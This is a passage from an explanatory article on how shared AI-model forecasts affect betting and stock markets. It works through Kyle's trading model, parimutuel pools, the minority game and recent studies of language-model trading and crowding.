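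Models can also place the same trades without holding the same forecast. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, recorded daily Buy and Sell calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks between February and November 2026. When all three made a call on the same stock in a calm market, all three calls were Buy 97% of the time. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent forecasters. A majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, but would have been right 64.9% of the time if the models had been equally accurate and independent.

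Much of the 0.96 follows from the Buy calls. Three models that always say Buy are all right when the stock rises and all wrong when it falls, whatever their reasons. The record also leaves out days when a model recommended holding. Claude made 1,109 calls, but all three models called the same stock on the same day only 189 times. Sells were 28% of DeepSeek's calls and 2% of Claude's. The models were therefore less alike overall than the 97% suggests.

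In calm markets, the unanimous Buys were right 61.9% of the time, while stocks in the sample rose 53.2% of the time. All of Claude's calls together, nearly all of them Buys, were right only 48.1% of the time. The models may have agreed on better stocks, but there were just 97 unanimous Buys, and many covered overlapping periods.

Whether a model trades can depend on the wording of the news. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, ran simulated markets with five agents each from Llama, Qwen and Mistral. One version of a layoff announcement gave the facts, and another added an explanation. With the explanation, Mistral agents traded at 75% of their opportunities instead of 14%, and their share of all orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%. Across the 30 paired simulations, the agents went from 54 more sell orders than buy orders to 55 more buys than sells.

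Mistral agents made up a third of the population in both versions. A list of the models that traders use therefore doesn't show which models produced the orders on a given day. The models were small and their orders barely moved the price, so the size of the effect may be very different elsewhere.

### Whether mixing models helps

Begin and colleagues tried three ways of making their agents less alike. The first was to vary the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Giving the ten agents different temperatures lowered the error correlation from 0.60 to 0.45, but accuracy fell from 70.4% to 66.0%. Randomness can make forecasters look independent without giving them new information. When every agent used a very high temperature, the effective number rose to 3.4, but single-agent accuracy fell to 61.9%. Effective numbers are therefore comparable only between groups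 whose members are about equally accurate.

Giving each agent a different role, such as sceptic or subject expert, worked better. The correlation fell to 0.44 and the market was right 73.2% of the time, though the gain in accuracy could be due to chance.

Mixing model families lowered the correlation most, to 0.40. Begin and colleagues estimate that ten agents are then worth about 2.2 independent forecasters, but this assumes that every pair of agents comes from different families. With five Llama agents and five Qwen agents, 20 of the 45 pairs are copies of the same model. Based on the correlations measured for these families, the ten agents are worth about 1.9 independent forecasters, and adding more agents from the two families would not raise that number much above 2.

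A simple average of many models can still be a poor forecast. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models about 94 questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. The questions were settled after the models' training data ended. The average of the 15 forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. A formula that used earlier questions to weight each model scored 0.241. It tended to give more weight to models whose errors differed from the others', rather than to the most accurate models.

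Douven also got most of this improvement with just two models. A formula using only the difference between Gemini Pro's forecast and Claude Haiku's scored 0.243. That formula can only produce probabilities between 27% and 73%, so some of the gain probably came from making overconfident forecasts less extreme. Neither score is far below 0.25, and Douven found the Manifold price much more accurate than the models, even when using the price from the date their training data ended.

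Accuracy can matter more than variety among models. In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, companies that used the latest models chose better candidates than companies that picked models at random, even though the latest models were more alike. Chen found that on tasks with checkable answers, combining models rarely beat the best single model, and any gains came from combining models that failed on different questions.

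Averaging several models' forecasts also helps a bettor less than it helps someone who only wants a good forecast, because other bettors can average the same few public chatbots and get nearly the same number.

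## How competition moves a shared forecast into the price

Bettors with the same good forecast all want the same side of the bet, and each bet makes the price worse for the others. In 1985 the economist Albert Kyle published a model that shows how much of the edge remains. He designed it to study insider trading in shares, but it fits any market where a price-setter deals with both informed and uninformed customers.

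### Kyle's model

*Strategic trade models of asymmetric information*, a set of lecture notes from the University at Buffalo, describes the version with a single round of trading, which has three kinds of participant. An informed trader knows what the asset is worth. Casual traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value. A market maker sees only the total of everyone's orders and sets one price for all of them. Because the market maker can't tell the informed order from the casual ones, it raises the price a little for every contract of net buying.

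Suppose a contract starts at 50 cents, and n traders all know it is worth 60. Let g be the gap between the value and the starting price, and let λ be the amount the market maker raises the price for each contract bought.

One more contract earns a trader whatever gap is left after everyone has traded. It also raises the price of every contract that the trader is buying by λ, so a trader who buys x contracts stops when the remaining gap equals λx. If all n traders buy x contracts each, the price rises by λnx, which gives:

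g − λnx = λx, so x = g / (λ(n + 1))

Together, n traders move the price n/(n + 1) of the way to their shared forecast. A lone trader stops halfway because buying more would add more to the cost of the rest of the order than the extra contracts would earn. When there are several traders, each ignores how much their buying raises the others' costs, so together they move the price further.

The market maker loses money to the informed traders and makes money from the casual ones, and competition from other market makers holds λ at the level where the two cancel out. A casual order of u contracts moves the price against its owner by λu and so costs λu². If N is the typical size of the net casual order and S the typical size of the gap (both are standard deviations), casual traders lose λN² on average. The informed traders together make nS²/(λ(n + 1)²). Setting these equal gives:

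λ = (S/N) × √n / (n + 1)

The informed traders' combined profit equals the casual traders' losses, λN²:

combined profit = S × N × √n / (n + 1)

profit per trader = S × N / (√n (n + 1))

The table uses a typical gap of 10 cents and a typical net casual order of 1,000 contracts, so S × N is $100. The edge is the remaining gap divided by the price paid.

| Traders with the forecast | Contracts each buys | Average price | Edge before fees | Combined profit | Profit each | Gap left out of the price |
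|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 55.0¢ | 9.1% | $50.00 (0.50) | $50.00 | 50% |
| 4 | 500 | 58.0¢ | 3.4% | $40.00 (0.40) | $10.00 | 20% |
| 9 | 333 | 59.0¢ | 1.7% | $30.00 (0.30) | $3.33 | 10% |
| 100 | 100 | 59.9¢ | 0.17% | $9.90 (0.099) | $0.10 | 1% |

As more traders compete, their total profit shrinks and each trader gets a smaller share of it. When there are already many traders, quadrupling their number cuts each one's profit to about an eighth.

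All four traders would do better if they could agree to buy fewer contracts. If each bought 250 and the market maker still priced as if it faced one informed trader, they would make $50 together, or $12.50 each. But each trader has a reason to break the agreement. If three of them buy 250, the fourth does best by buying 625, which earns $19.53 and cuts the others to $7.81 each.

The model leaves out fees. On Kalshi, the fee for a 58-cent contract is about 1.7 cents, so four traders who ignored it would keep 0.3 cents of the remaining 2-cent gap, and five would lose money. Traders who allowed for the fee would buy less, and the price would stop about 1.7 cents short of 60 however many joined.

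The model also assumes that traders know how many others have the forecast and that the amount of casual trading stays the same. If traders guess too low about how many others have the forecast, they can push the price past the true value. Casual trading is the informed traders' only source of profit, and doubling it doubles their profit. But for each of a hundred informed traders to make as much as each of four does, there would need to be about a hundred times as much casual trading. If nobody trades casually and everybody has the same forecast, there is nobody to bet against. In a later model by Kyle and co-authors, traders disagree about their information, and trading stops if they don't disagree enough.

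### Forecasts that are similar but not identical

People who consult different AI models hold forecasts that overlap without being equal, and those forecasts contain errors. Kyle's reasoning extends to this case. Suppose each trader's forecast has an error as large as the market's own uncertainty about the value, and every pair of traders has the same error correlation, ρ. The share of the information about the value that reaches the price is then:

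share in the price = n / (4 + (n − 1)(1 + ρ))

With nine traders, the same typical gap and the same casual trading as before, the results are:

| Error correlation | Combined profit | Profit each | Information left out of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $35.40 | $3.93 | 25% |
| 0.40 | $27.90 | $3.10 | 41% |
| 0.70 | $24.10 | $2.68 | 49% |
| 1 | $21.20 | $2.36 | 55% |

A trader with one of these forecasts and no rivals would make $35.40. Competing against eight rivals therefore reduces profit far more than the similarity of their models does. Using a different model from everyone else raises a trader's profit from $2.36 to at most $3.93, as long as the other eight also use different models from one another.

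The correlation, ρ, matters more for the price. As the number of traders grows, the share of information in the price approaches 1/(1 + ρ). At 0.70, the correlation that Begin and colleagues measured among copies of Llama, that share never passes 59%. Someone with a forecast from another source could still profit in that market after competition had removed the crowd's own edge.

### What happens when trading continues

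Kyle also studied a lone trader who can trade many times, as real markets allow. That trader splits the order into small pieces and hides them among casual orders, so the price adjusts slowly. With continuous trading, the trader makes twice the single-round profit, or $100 instead of $50 in the example.

Waiting to trade stops working once someone else has the same information, because the other trader moves the price first. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, found that informed traders compete so aggressively that most of what they all know enters the price very quickly. As the time between rounds of trading shrinks to zero, all of it enters immediately. In their model, having any rival at all matters more than the number of rivals. Bettors who share a forecast face the same pressure, so they race to bet first.

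The result changes when the traders' information only partly overlaps. In *Strategic Trading When Agents Forecast the Forecasts of Others*, Foster and Viswanathan (1996) gave each trader a different noisy estimate. Suppose two traders have estimates of 64 and 56 cents, the contract is worth the average of the two, and the price starts at 50. Both buy at first, competing much as identical traders would. Once the price is near 60, one wants to keep buying and the other wants to sell. Each now expects the other's trades to give it a better price, so both gain by waiting, and some of their information takes longer to reach the price.

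Back, Cao and Willard (2000), in *Imperfect Competition among Informed Traders*, solved the same problem for continuous trading. They found that when competing traders have different information, the price reflects more of it early on than it would with a lone informed trader, but less after some point. When the traders' information matches perfectly, the model has no stable solution of the usual kind, which agrees with the earlier finding that identical traders would reveal everything immediately.

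For AI forecasts, these models imply that the edge from predictions everyone's chatbots share should disappear first. Any edge from a bettor's own data may last longer. The models also assume that every trader is watching and ready to trade, which is more realistic for the Premier League than for a market with a few hundred dollars in it.

### Why some edge has to remain

Grossman and Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that prices must stay wrong by enough to pay for research, which limits how far competition can move a forecast into the price. In their model, traders can either pay for information or infer part of it from the price for free. More traders pay until the extra profit just covers the cost, and casual trading keeps the price noisy enough for them to earn that profit.

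If the forecast in Kyle's example costs each trader $3 in research, nine traders can each make $3.33 before that cost. A tenth would reduce this to $2.87 each, so no tenth trader enters, and 10% of the gap stays out of the price. If the forecast costs 10 cents, traders keep entering until there are 99, and only 1% of the gap is left.

By this argument, the remaining edge should cover a bettor's costs but not provide a profit beyond them. A forecast that anyone can get from a chatbot for a few cents should leave an edge worth a few cents, plus whatever compensates for fees, risk and the effort of placing the bet. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, similarly expects the advantage in finance that uses AI to move from finding patterns, which has become easy, to checking whether they are real.

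### Published patterns in shares and baseball

Finance researchers regularly publish patterns that predicted share returns in the past, such as the tendency of recent winners to keep rising. Publication gives every fund the same forecast at about the same time. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) tracks 97 of these patterns. For each one, it compares three periods by the profit from buying the shares that the pattern favoured and selling the others. The periods are the years that the original study covered, the years between the end of its data and its publication, and the years after publication.

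Profits were 26% lower in the second period than in the original data, and 58% lower in the third. A pattern that originally earned 1% a month would have earned about 0.74% and then 0.42%. Some patterns were flukes that researchers found by testing many possibilities, and these would fade even if nobody read the paper. McLean and Pontiff assume that flukes explain at most the 26% drop, which leaves 32 percentage points of the 58% drop to be explained by people trading on what they had read.

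The patterns did not disappear, and they held up better among shares that are risky or hard to trade. Published patterns also began to move together more closely, probably because the same investors now held all of them. Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies across the Globe*, tested 241 patterns in 39 national stock markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. American funds may compete harder, or trading costs elsewhere may keep them out. Either way, publishing a forecast doesn't guarantee that trading will eliminate the profit from it.

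Something similar happened in baseball after Michael Lewis published his best-seller *Moneyball* (2003), which described how the Oakland Athletics won games on a small budget by hiring players whom other teams undervalued, especially batters who often reached base. Hakes and Sauer (2006), in *An Economic Evaluation of the Moneyball Hypothesis*, first checked whether Oakland was right. Using team results from 1999 to 2003, they found that a point of on-base percentage (how often a batter reaches base) added more than twice as much to a team's winning percentage as a point of slugging percentage, which measures power hitting.

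They then compared batters' salaries from 2000 to 2004 with their performance in the previous season, allowing for factors such as playing time and whether the player was free to change teams. Slugging paid more than reaching base until 2003, but reaching base paid more in 2004, the first season after the book. Other teams had also hired people from Oakland, including Paul DePodesta, who took over the Los Angeles Dodgers that year, so the book may have been only one way the idea spread.

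The evidence for the reversal is thin because it comes from a single season of salaries. But Oakland had been making the playoffs on a small payroll since 2000, and its advantage lasted while other teams either didn't know about the statistic or didn't believe in it. A betting forecast likewise has little effect on the price when few people have it or few trust it.

### Stock forecasts from ChatGPT

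In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) looked for the same decline in a language model's forecasts. The latest version, from October 2025, uses 159,137 news headlines about 4,123 American companies between October 2021 and May 2024. They asked GPT-4 whether each headline was good or bad for the company's share price in the short term. The model's training data ended in September 2021, so it didn't include the headlines or the price movements that followed.

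Most of the price movement came before anyone could trade on the headline. Shares with good overnight news opened 1.27% higher on average, and shares with bad news opened 1.79% lower. Prices then drifted in the same direction for about two more days, and the drift was much stronger in small companies. Buying the shares with good news at the opening price, shorting those with bad news and closing the positions the same day earned an average of 0.34% a day before costs. About three-quarters of that came from the short positions.

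The annualised Sharpe ratio, which divides a strategy's average return by how much the return varies, fell in every period. The last column gives a rough standard error, one divided by the square root of the number of years.

| Period | Sharpe ratio | Rough standard error |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 | 2.0 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.5 |

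Lopez-Lira and Tang read the decline as suggestive evidence that investors were using language models and pricing the news faster. The overall fall is probably too large to be luck, but the last step, from 2.33 to 1.22, could easily be. The timing also fits their explanation poorly, because the largest drop came between late 2021 and 2022, and OpenAI only launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Some funds used earlier language models, so AI could still have played a part, but ordinary ChatGPT users could not have caused that drop. Market conditions also changed a great deal in 2022, when interest rates rose sharply.

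Trading costs make the edge smaller still, because the strategy replaced almost its whole portfolio every day. A cost of 0.1% for each purchase and later sale cut the Sharpe ratio for the full period from 2.97 to 1.29, and at 0.2% the strategy lost money. Large investors would also move prices against themselves, especially in the small companies where the drift was strongest.

The drift also depended on the type of news. After earnings reports and clinical trial results, GPT-4's reading of the headline was right about the first reaction but didn't predict any further drift, so the price had already adjusted. After reports of company insiders buying or selling shares, prices drifted another 0.26% in the direction GPT-4 indicated, and after announcements of presentations at healthcare conferences they drifted 0.34%. Investors watch earnings closely, but many probably ignore conference announcements.

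More recent work suggests that harder reading still gives an edge. Lehner (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule*, found that a language model's reading of public documents predicted later returns, and did so more strongly for companies that many analysts follow. Lehner attributes this to the difficulty of combining information scattered across many documents, which analysts' attention alone doesn't solve.

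Some investors have profited from adopting generative AI early. *Generative AI and Asset Management* compares hedge funds before and after they adopted it with funds that didn't, and estimates the adopters' advantage at 2% to 4% a year. Other kinds of fund gained nothing. The gains came from funds with AI specialists on staff, so they may reflect skilled employees as much as the model.

### What happened when ChatGPT went down

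Long-term trends have many possible causes. ChatGPT outages give a cleaner test, because they remove the tool from everyone at once, at times unrelated to the stock market. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) studied eight outages during American trading hours between February and August 2023, which lasted from about 18 minutes to four hours.

Trading volume fell during the outages, most of all in companies that had just released news and in those with many short-term institutional owners. Two articles from the researchers' university give different figures for the drop. Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, puts it at roughly 10% of average volume, while Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, puts it at roughly 6%. The decline didn't begin until about half an hour after an outage started, which fits people using ChatGPT to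 read and think about news rather than to place orders.

Individual trades also moved prices less during the outages, and returns varied less. Cheng and colleagues say both changes fit a fall in informed trading. They also found that AI-assisted trading made share prices better predictors of companies' later results. Cheng told Lee that this was true when relatively few people traded on ChatGPT's answers, and might not be if everyone did.

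According to WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025), ordinary investors' trades began to match AI's assessment of company news almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, and the match weakened during ChatGPT outages. Short sellers, the professionals who bet on prices falling, had already been trading in line with that assessment for years. If this is right, many of the ordinary investors were trading on a forecast that was already partly in the price.

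The largest outage study, *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026), reaches the gloomier conclusion that ChatGPT seems to have been making investors' trades more alike. It compared each five-minute interval during 21 outages in 2023 and 2024 with the same time of day in the previous five trading days. Trading by individual investors fell by 5.6% during the outages. Share prices also moved together less, with the strongest common factor across the market explaining 11.4% of the variation in returns during outages and 17.0% at other times.

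Trading that puts information into a price should move it for good. When ChatGPT was available, heavy selling by individual investors was followed by price falls over the next few minutes that reversed within three to five days, which looks more like overreaction. The pattern disappeared during ChatGPT outages, but that difference is only weakly significant, and there was no comparable result for buying. The study also had no records of what people asked ChatGPT or what it told them.

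In *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption*, more users of language models bring more information into the market but also more shared mistakes, so as adoption spreads, prices first become more accurate and then less accurate. The paper estimates that accuracy peaked around October 2023, about ten and a half months after ChatGPT's launch. If that is right, extra users stopped making stock prices more accurate long before today's models existed. Newer models make fewer mistakes, though, which could move the peak.

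### Trading programs that held back

Kyle's traders compete because each can gain by trading more than the others. Reinforcement-learning programs, which try different actions and repeat the profitable ones, don't always learn this. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which such programs replace the informed traders. Yang (2025), in slides discussing the paper, describes the market as a repeated and more general version of Kyle's.

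The programs settled on cautious trading and made higher profits than they would have under competition, even though they could not communicate and were not told to cooperate. The price reflected less of their information. They behaved more like the four traders in the earlier example who agreed to buy 250 contracts each.

Dou and colleagues found two ways this happened. In one, casual trading was small enough that an unusually large order showed up in the price. The programs learned to trade cautiously until the price moved sharply, then aggressively for a while. Abandoning caution early set off a costly burst of competition, so no program gained by doing it.

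In noisier markets the cause was a flaw in how the programs learned. A program would try a large order, lose money because casual trades happened to move the price the wrong way, and avoid large orders from then on, even though they would have been profitable on average. In *'Artificial stupidity' made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised* (Rogelberg, 2025), Dou said, "They just believed sub-optimal trading behavior as optimal." Because every program made the same mistake, they all profited from it.

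Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collusion" because the Wharton paper says the programs had no agreement and no intent. For someone trying to keep an edge, the name matters less than whether the restraint would survive outside the simulation. The restraint needs a group of traders who meet repeatedly. A betting exchange is open to anyone, and one newcomer who has the same forecast and doesn't hold back can take most of the profit, as the fourth trader did in the example. The programs were also much simpler than language models, which have already read about competition and don't have to learn it by losing money.

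### Language models in an auction

Language models can fail to compete for other reasons. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, September 2026) used language models to repeat an auction experiment with human traders that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers could each trade one unit per round. Each buyer had a private maximum price and each seller a private minimum, spread evenly from $0.75 to $3.25. If everyone who can gain from trading does so, six trades take place at around $2.00. No trader knows this, but people find that price after a few rounds.

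In the AI version, the market picked agents one at a time at random, up to 300 times per round. The chosen agent could improve on the best offer or accept one from the other side. Each market used copies of a single model and ran for five rounds. The researchers repeated this ten times per model. Price spread in the table measures how far trades were from $2.00, as a percentage of that price. The last column is the agents' gains from trade as a share of the $7.50 a round they would gain if every worthwhile trade happened.

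| Traders | Trades, first and last round | Price spread, first and last round | Gains achieved, first and last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith, 1962) | 5 and 6 | 11.8% and 3.5% | not available |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 and 6.2 | 27.6% and 11.7% | 79% and 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 and 4.1 | 24.7% and 28.1% | 83% and 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6 and 3.5 | 20.1% and 15.6% | 47% and 67% |

None of the models reached the efficient outcome, and only the smallest moved steadily towards it. The agents usually improved on the best offer by one cent and waited. GPT-5.4 agents rarely accepted an offer until the gap between buyers and sellers was almost zero, and the round often ended before that happened. Gemini agents were willing to trade across a gap of about 50 cents, so they completed more trades, but at widely varying prices.

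The cap on turns explains part of the result, as Struski and colleagues acknowledge, because more time might have led to more trades. The human figures come from a single session, so they are only a rough comparison. Each trader also knew only their own limit, whereas people who ask the same chatbot about a football match share a forecast. The experiment therefore tests the assumption that traders will compete, not how fast a shared forecast enters the price.

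On that assumption the agents did badly, and unlike the learning programs, they earned less as a result. In the last round, GPT-5.4 agents failed to capture a third of the possible gains. A person or a simple program willing to accept a reasonable offer could have taken some of that money. If agents like these became common on a betting exchange, prices might reflect their forecasts more slowly than Kyle's model predicts, and the edge would last longer for whoever traded first. However, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are older models, and a line in the instructions about the cost of not trading might change their behavior.

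## When too many people act on the same forecast

Competition in Kyle's model shrinks the edge but never turns it into a loss, because every trader knows how many others have the same forecast and buys less to allow for them. People who ask a chatbot about a horse race don't know how many others asked the same question. If each of them bets as though nobody else had the forecast, they can lose money on a correct forecast. This happens most easily in a parimutuel pool, where everyone who backs the winner gets the final odds, however early they bet.

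### How a correct forecast loses money

Suppose a pool holds $100,000, with $20,000 on one horse, and the takeout is 17%. The odds are 83,000/20,000, or 4.15. If an AI model correctly estimates that the horse has a 30% chance of winning, the first extra dollar bet on it has an edge of 0.30 × 4.15 − 1, or 24.5%.

If p is the true chance, t the takeout and s the horse's share of the pool, the odds are (1 − t)/s, which gives:

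edge = p(1 − t)/s − 1

Here p(1 − t) is 0.249, so the edge disappears once the horse has 24.9% of the pool, which takes about $6,500 in extra bets on it.

A lone bettor should stop well before that, like the lone trader in Kyle's model. A stake of x dollars has an expected profit of:

x × (0.249 × (100,000 + x)/(20,000 + x) − 1)

The best stake is about $3,030. It lowers the odds to 3.71 and the edge to 11.4%, for an expected profit of $345.

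Now suppose several people get the same forecast and all bet in the last few seconds, too late to react to each other.

| Bettors | How they choose their stakes | Stake each | Final odds | Edge | Expected profit each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alone | $3,030 | 3.71 | 11.4% | $345 |
| 10 | Allowing for each other | $590 | 3.39 | 1.8% | $10 |
| 2 | As if alone | $3,030 | 3.38 | 1.3% | $40 |
| 3 | As if alone | $3,030 | 3.11 | −6.6% | −$201 |
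| 10 | As if alone | $3,030 | 2.15 | −35.5% | −$1,077 |

Ten bettors who allow for each other still make a profit, but only about $104 between them. Ten who each bet as if they were alone put another $30,300 on the horse. At the final odds of 2.15, the horse would have to win 46.5% of the time for them to break even.

The forecast was right in every row of the table because the horse wins 30% of the time whether one person backs it or ten do. A later check of the model's accuracy would therefore reveal no error. A test on past races could also miss the problem if it added only the bettor's own stake to the old pools. It would show an average profit of $345 on races like this one.

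Adjusting stakes for other bettors works only if the bettors know how many there are. If an eleventh person joins the ten and also stakes $590, everyone's profit falls almost to zero. If twenty people each stake $590, each loses about $74.

The crowd's mistake does not necessarily give anyone else an edge. After the ten bets, the other horses have a 70% chance of containing the winner but hold only 61% of the pool. Someone who spread money across them in proportion to the pool would still lose about 5% on average, because the takeout is larger than the mistake. (A bettor who gets a rebate might make a profit.)

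At bookmakers and exchanges, bettors keep the odds they took, so a crowd betting on the same forecast mostly hurts latecomers who don't check the odds, including people whose software accepts any available odds.

### The El Farol problem

*Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) describes a standard puzzle in economics about a good choice that goes bad when too many people make it. Each week, 100 people decide whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, where the evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 of them turn up. They can't consult each other, and they know only how many people came in past weeks.

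Suppose 100 people each go to a bar only if they expect a quiet night. Any forecast they all share will be wrong, because if they expect a quiet night they all go and pack the bar, and if they expect a crowd they all stay home and leave it empty.

Arthur simulated people who used simple forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks". Each person had a random handful of these rules and followed whichever had been most accurate so far. Average attendance settled at 60, although the people who went kept changing. People had different rules, so their mistakes partly cancelled out.

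Arthur left readers to work out what would happen if everyone had the same set of rules. Everyone would see the same attendance figures, rank the rules identically and act on the same one, so attendance would be either 0 or 100 every week.

### The minority game

The physicists Challet and Zhang reduced the problem to the minority game in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*. In each round, an odd number of players choose side A or B at the same time, and those on the less popular side win. Players see only which side won in recent rounds. Each player has a few strategies, which are tables that give a choice for every possible sequence of recent winning sides, and uses the one that would have won most often so far.

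Players who could remember more rounds won more often, so a better forecasting method did give an edge. Challet and Zhang then repeatedly replaced the worst player with a copy of the best. When some copies received a new strategy at random, the group improved. When every copy was exact, clones of one successful player filled the population, causing "tremendous waste" because far too many players were on the same side.

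Savit, Manuca and Riolo, in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, explained why having too few strategies in circulation causes this. Suppose A, B and A won the last three rounds. The first time this happens, players split about evenly. If B wins, every strategy that chooses B after this history gains a point. The next time the same history comes up, players who have such a strategy tend to use it. If each player has two strategies, about three-quarters of them have at least one that chooses B, so B is crowded and loses.

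In their simulations with 101 players, nobody won more than half the time when players could remember fewer than six rounds, which kept the number of possible strategies small. The group usually did worse than if everyone had tossed coins. With longer memories, and so a wider range of strategies, some players won more than half the time. Bettors who all switch to the chatbot with the best recent results could similarly end up with too many people making the same bets.

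Kets (2007) explains in *The minority game* that if all players follow the same rule, the only stable one is to choose each side at random half the time. But players who think they can spot a pattern have a reason to stop choosing at random. Kets also points out that players in simulations of the game score their unused strategies without accounting for how using them might have changed which side won. A test on past races that leaves out other people's bets has a similar flaw.

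In the minority game, neither side is better in itself, so a player can profit only by predicting the other players. Betting is different because a horse with a 30% chance of winning keeps that chance whatever the crowd does, and a forecast of it is valuable until the odds reflect it. The game is therefore a good test of whether AI agents can avoid crowding each other, but a poor guide to how many bettors it takes to remove a real edge.

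### Whether AI models can avoid each other

Copies of the same language model have difficulty making different choices even when they are rewarded for it. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave people and 16 language models open-ended prompts, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. Some earned a reward for giving the same answer as a partner, and others for giving a different one.

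When rewarded for matching, two copies of a model gave the same answer 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two people. When rewarded for differing, the copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. The models often reasoned correctly that they should choose something obscure, but the copies frequently chose the same obscure answer.

Pairing different models reduced the number of matching answers, as did raising the temperature or telling a model to write a long list of answers and pick one at random. People were still better at giving different answers from one another, even when the models ran at very high temperatures. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference, so a bettor who adds "other people are asking you this too" to a prompt may not get a more distinctive forecast.

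In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had groups of three or four AI agents play a small version of the El Farol problem, in which each agent chose whether to go to a bar with room for only one or two of them. Too many agents went in 53.8% of rounds with smaller models and 72.5% with larger ones. If each agent had gone at random with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents, the bar would have been overcrowded only about 26% to 31% of the time in two of the set-ups.

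That comparison is harsh on the agents, because they were told to maximise their own points and also earned a point for staying away when the bar was too full. Selfish players who randomised as well as they could would overfill the bar 50% of the time with three agents and one place, and about 57% of the time with four agents and two places. The smaller models' results are consistent with these rates. The larger models did worse, but Mori and Johnson did not keep the other conditions the same, so model size may not be the reason.

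### When the better model stops being an advantage

Chong, Khor and Ismady tested whether a better model loses its advantage as more players use it (*Crowded at the Frontier*, 2026). They put copies of a stronger and a weaker model into the same minority game and varied the number of each. Winners gained a point per round and losers lost one.

They first worked out what should happen in theory. Suppose that after a particular history each weaker agent chooses side A with probability 0.5 + ε, and each stronger agent spots this and chooses side B with probability q. The two tendencies balance when the share of stronger agents is:

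threshold share = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

With ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, the threshold is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. In a group of 100, the 75 weaker agents split 45 to 30 in favour of A and the 25 stronger agents split 20 to 5 in favour of B, so each side has 50. If there are fewer than 25 stronger agents, B is the minority side and the stronger agents win on average. Above 25, they crowd onto B and make it the majority side.

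The threshold is lower for a more reliable model. Raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers it from 25% to 20%, because each stronger agent takes up more room on the less popular side. The threshold rises if the weaker agents are more predictable.

Chong and colleagues compared two ways the stronger agents might behave beyond the threshold. If they herd, they all keep choosing B. In a very large group with these values, they go from earning 0.8 points per round more than the weaker agents to earning 0.8 points less as soon as they make up more than 25% of the group. If they share the winning places, just enough of them choose B to keep it the minority side, and their advantage shrinks gradually, to 0.4 points when they make up half the group. Beyond the threshold, a more reliable model brings no further reward even with perfect sharing, because the weaker agents leave only a limited number of winning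 places.

Each game in the experiment had eleven agents. The stronger model was Gemini 3.1 Pro with low reasoning effort, and the weaker was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Agents received the winning sides of the last three rounds and their own recent results, but not which models the others used. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and the results cover only the last 50.

| Pro agents out of 11 | Runs | Pro's points per round | Flash-Lite's points per round | Pro's advantage | Predicted if Pro agents herd | Predicted if they share |
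|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −0.13 | −0.25 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 3 | −0.26 | −0.24 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 |
| 6 | 2 | −0.46 | −0.13 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 |

Every average is negative because more agents lose than win in each round. If all eleven agents tossed coins, each would lose about 0.25 points per round on average. Flash-Lite did about as well as coin tossing in most games, and a lone Pro agent did better. But when all eleven agents were Pro, they lost 0.40 points each.

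These results fit herding much better than sharing, and they also fit the threshold formula. Chong and colleagues estimated q from the games with one Pro agent and ε from the games with none, which gave a threshold of 14%, between one and two agents out of eleven. Pro's measured advantage disappeared at about 13%.

However, this is a very small experiment with one pair of models and one prompt. The lone Pro agent's advantage was smaller than its standard error of 0.13, so there may have been no real advantage. The estimated threshold could be anywhere from 7% to 25%. Flash-Lite's choices were so close to random that Pro had very little to exploit.

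The loss with six Pro agents is larger and appeared in both runs, but it doesn't depend on Pro being a better forecaster, because six agents who tend to make the same choice will usually be the majority of eleven, whichever side they favour. Chong and colleagues calculated that six agents sharing a rule that ignored the others would do 0.28 points worse than the rest, close to the measured 0.33. They did not test whether six copies of a weaker model with an equally strong shared habit would lose as much. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that copies of a model crowd each other than that a better model makes the crowding worse.

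### Why private random numbers did not help

If similar bettors lose because they move together, each could use a private random number to decide whether to follow its forecast. This can work in the racing pool. Suppose each of the ten bettors has a one-in-ten chance of staking $3,030 and otherwise stays out. Each then makes about $9 per race on average, close to the $10 each would make if all ten bet $590 each. If each instead bets half the time, each loses about $300 per race on average.

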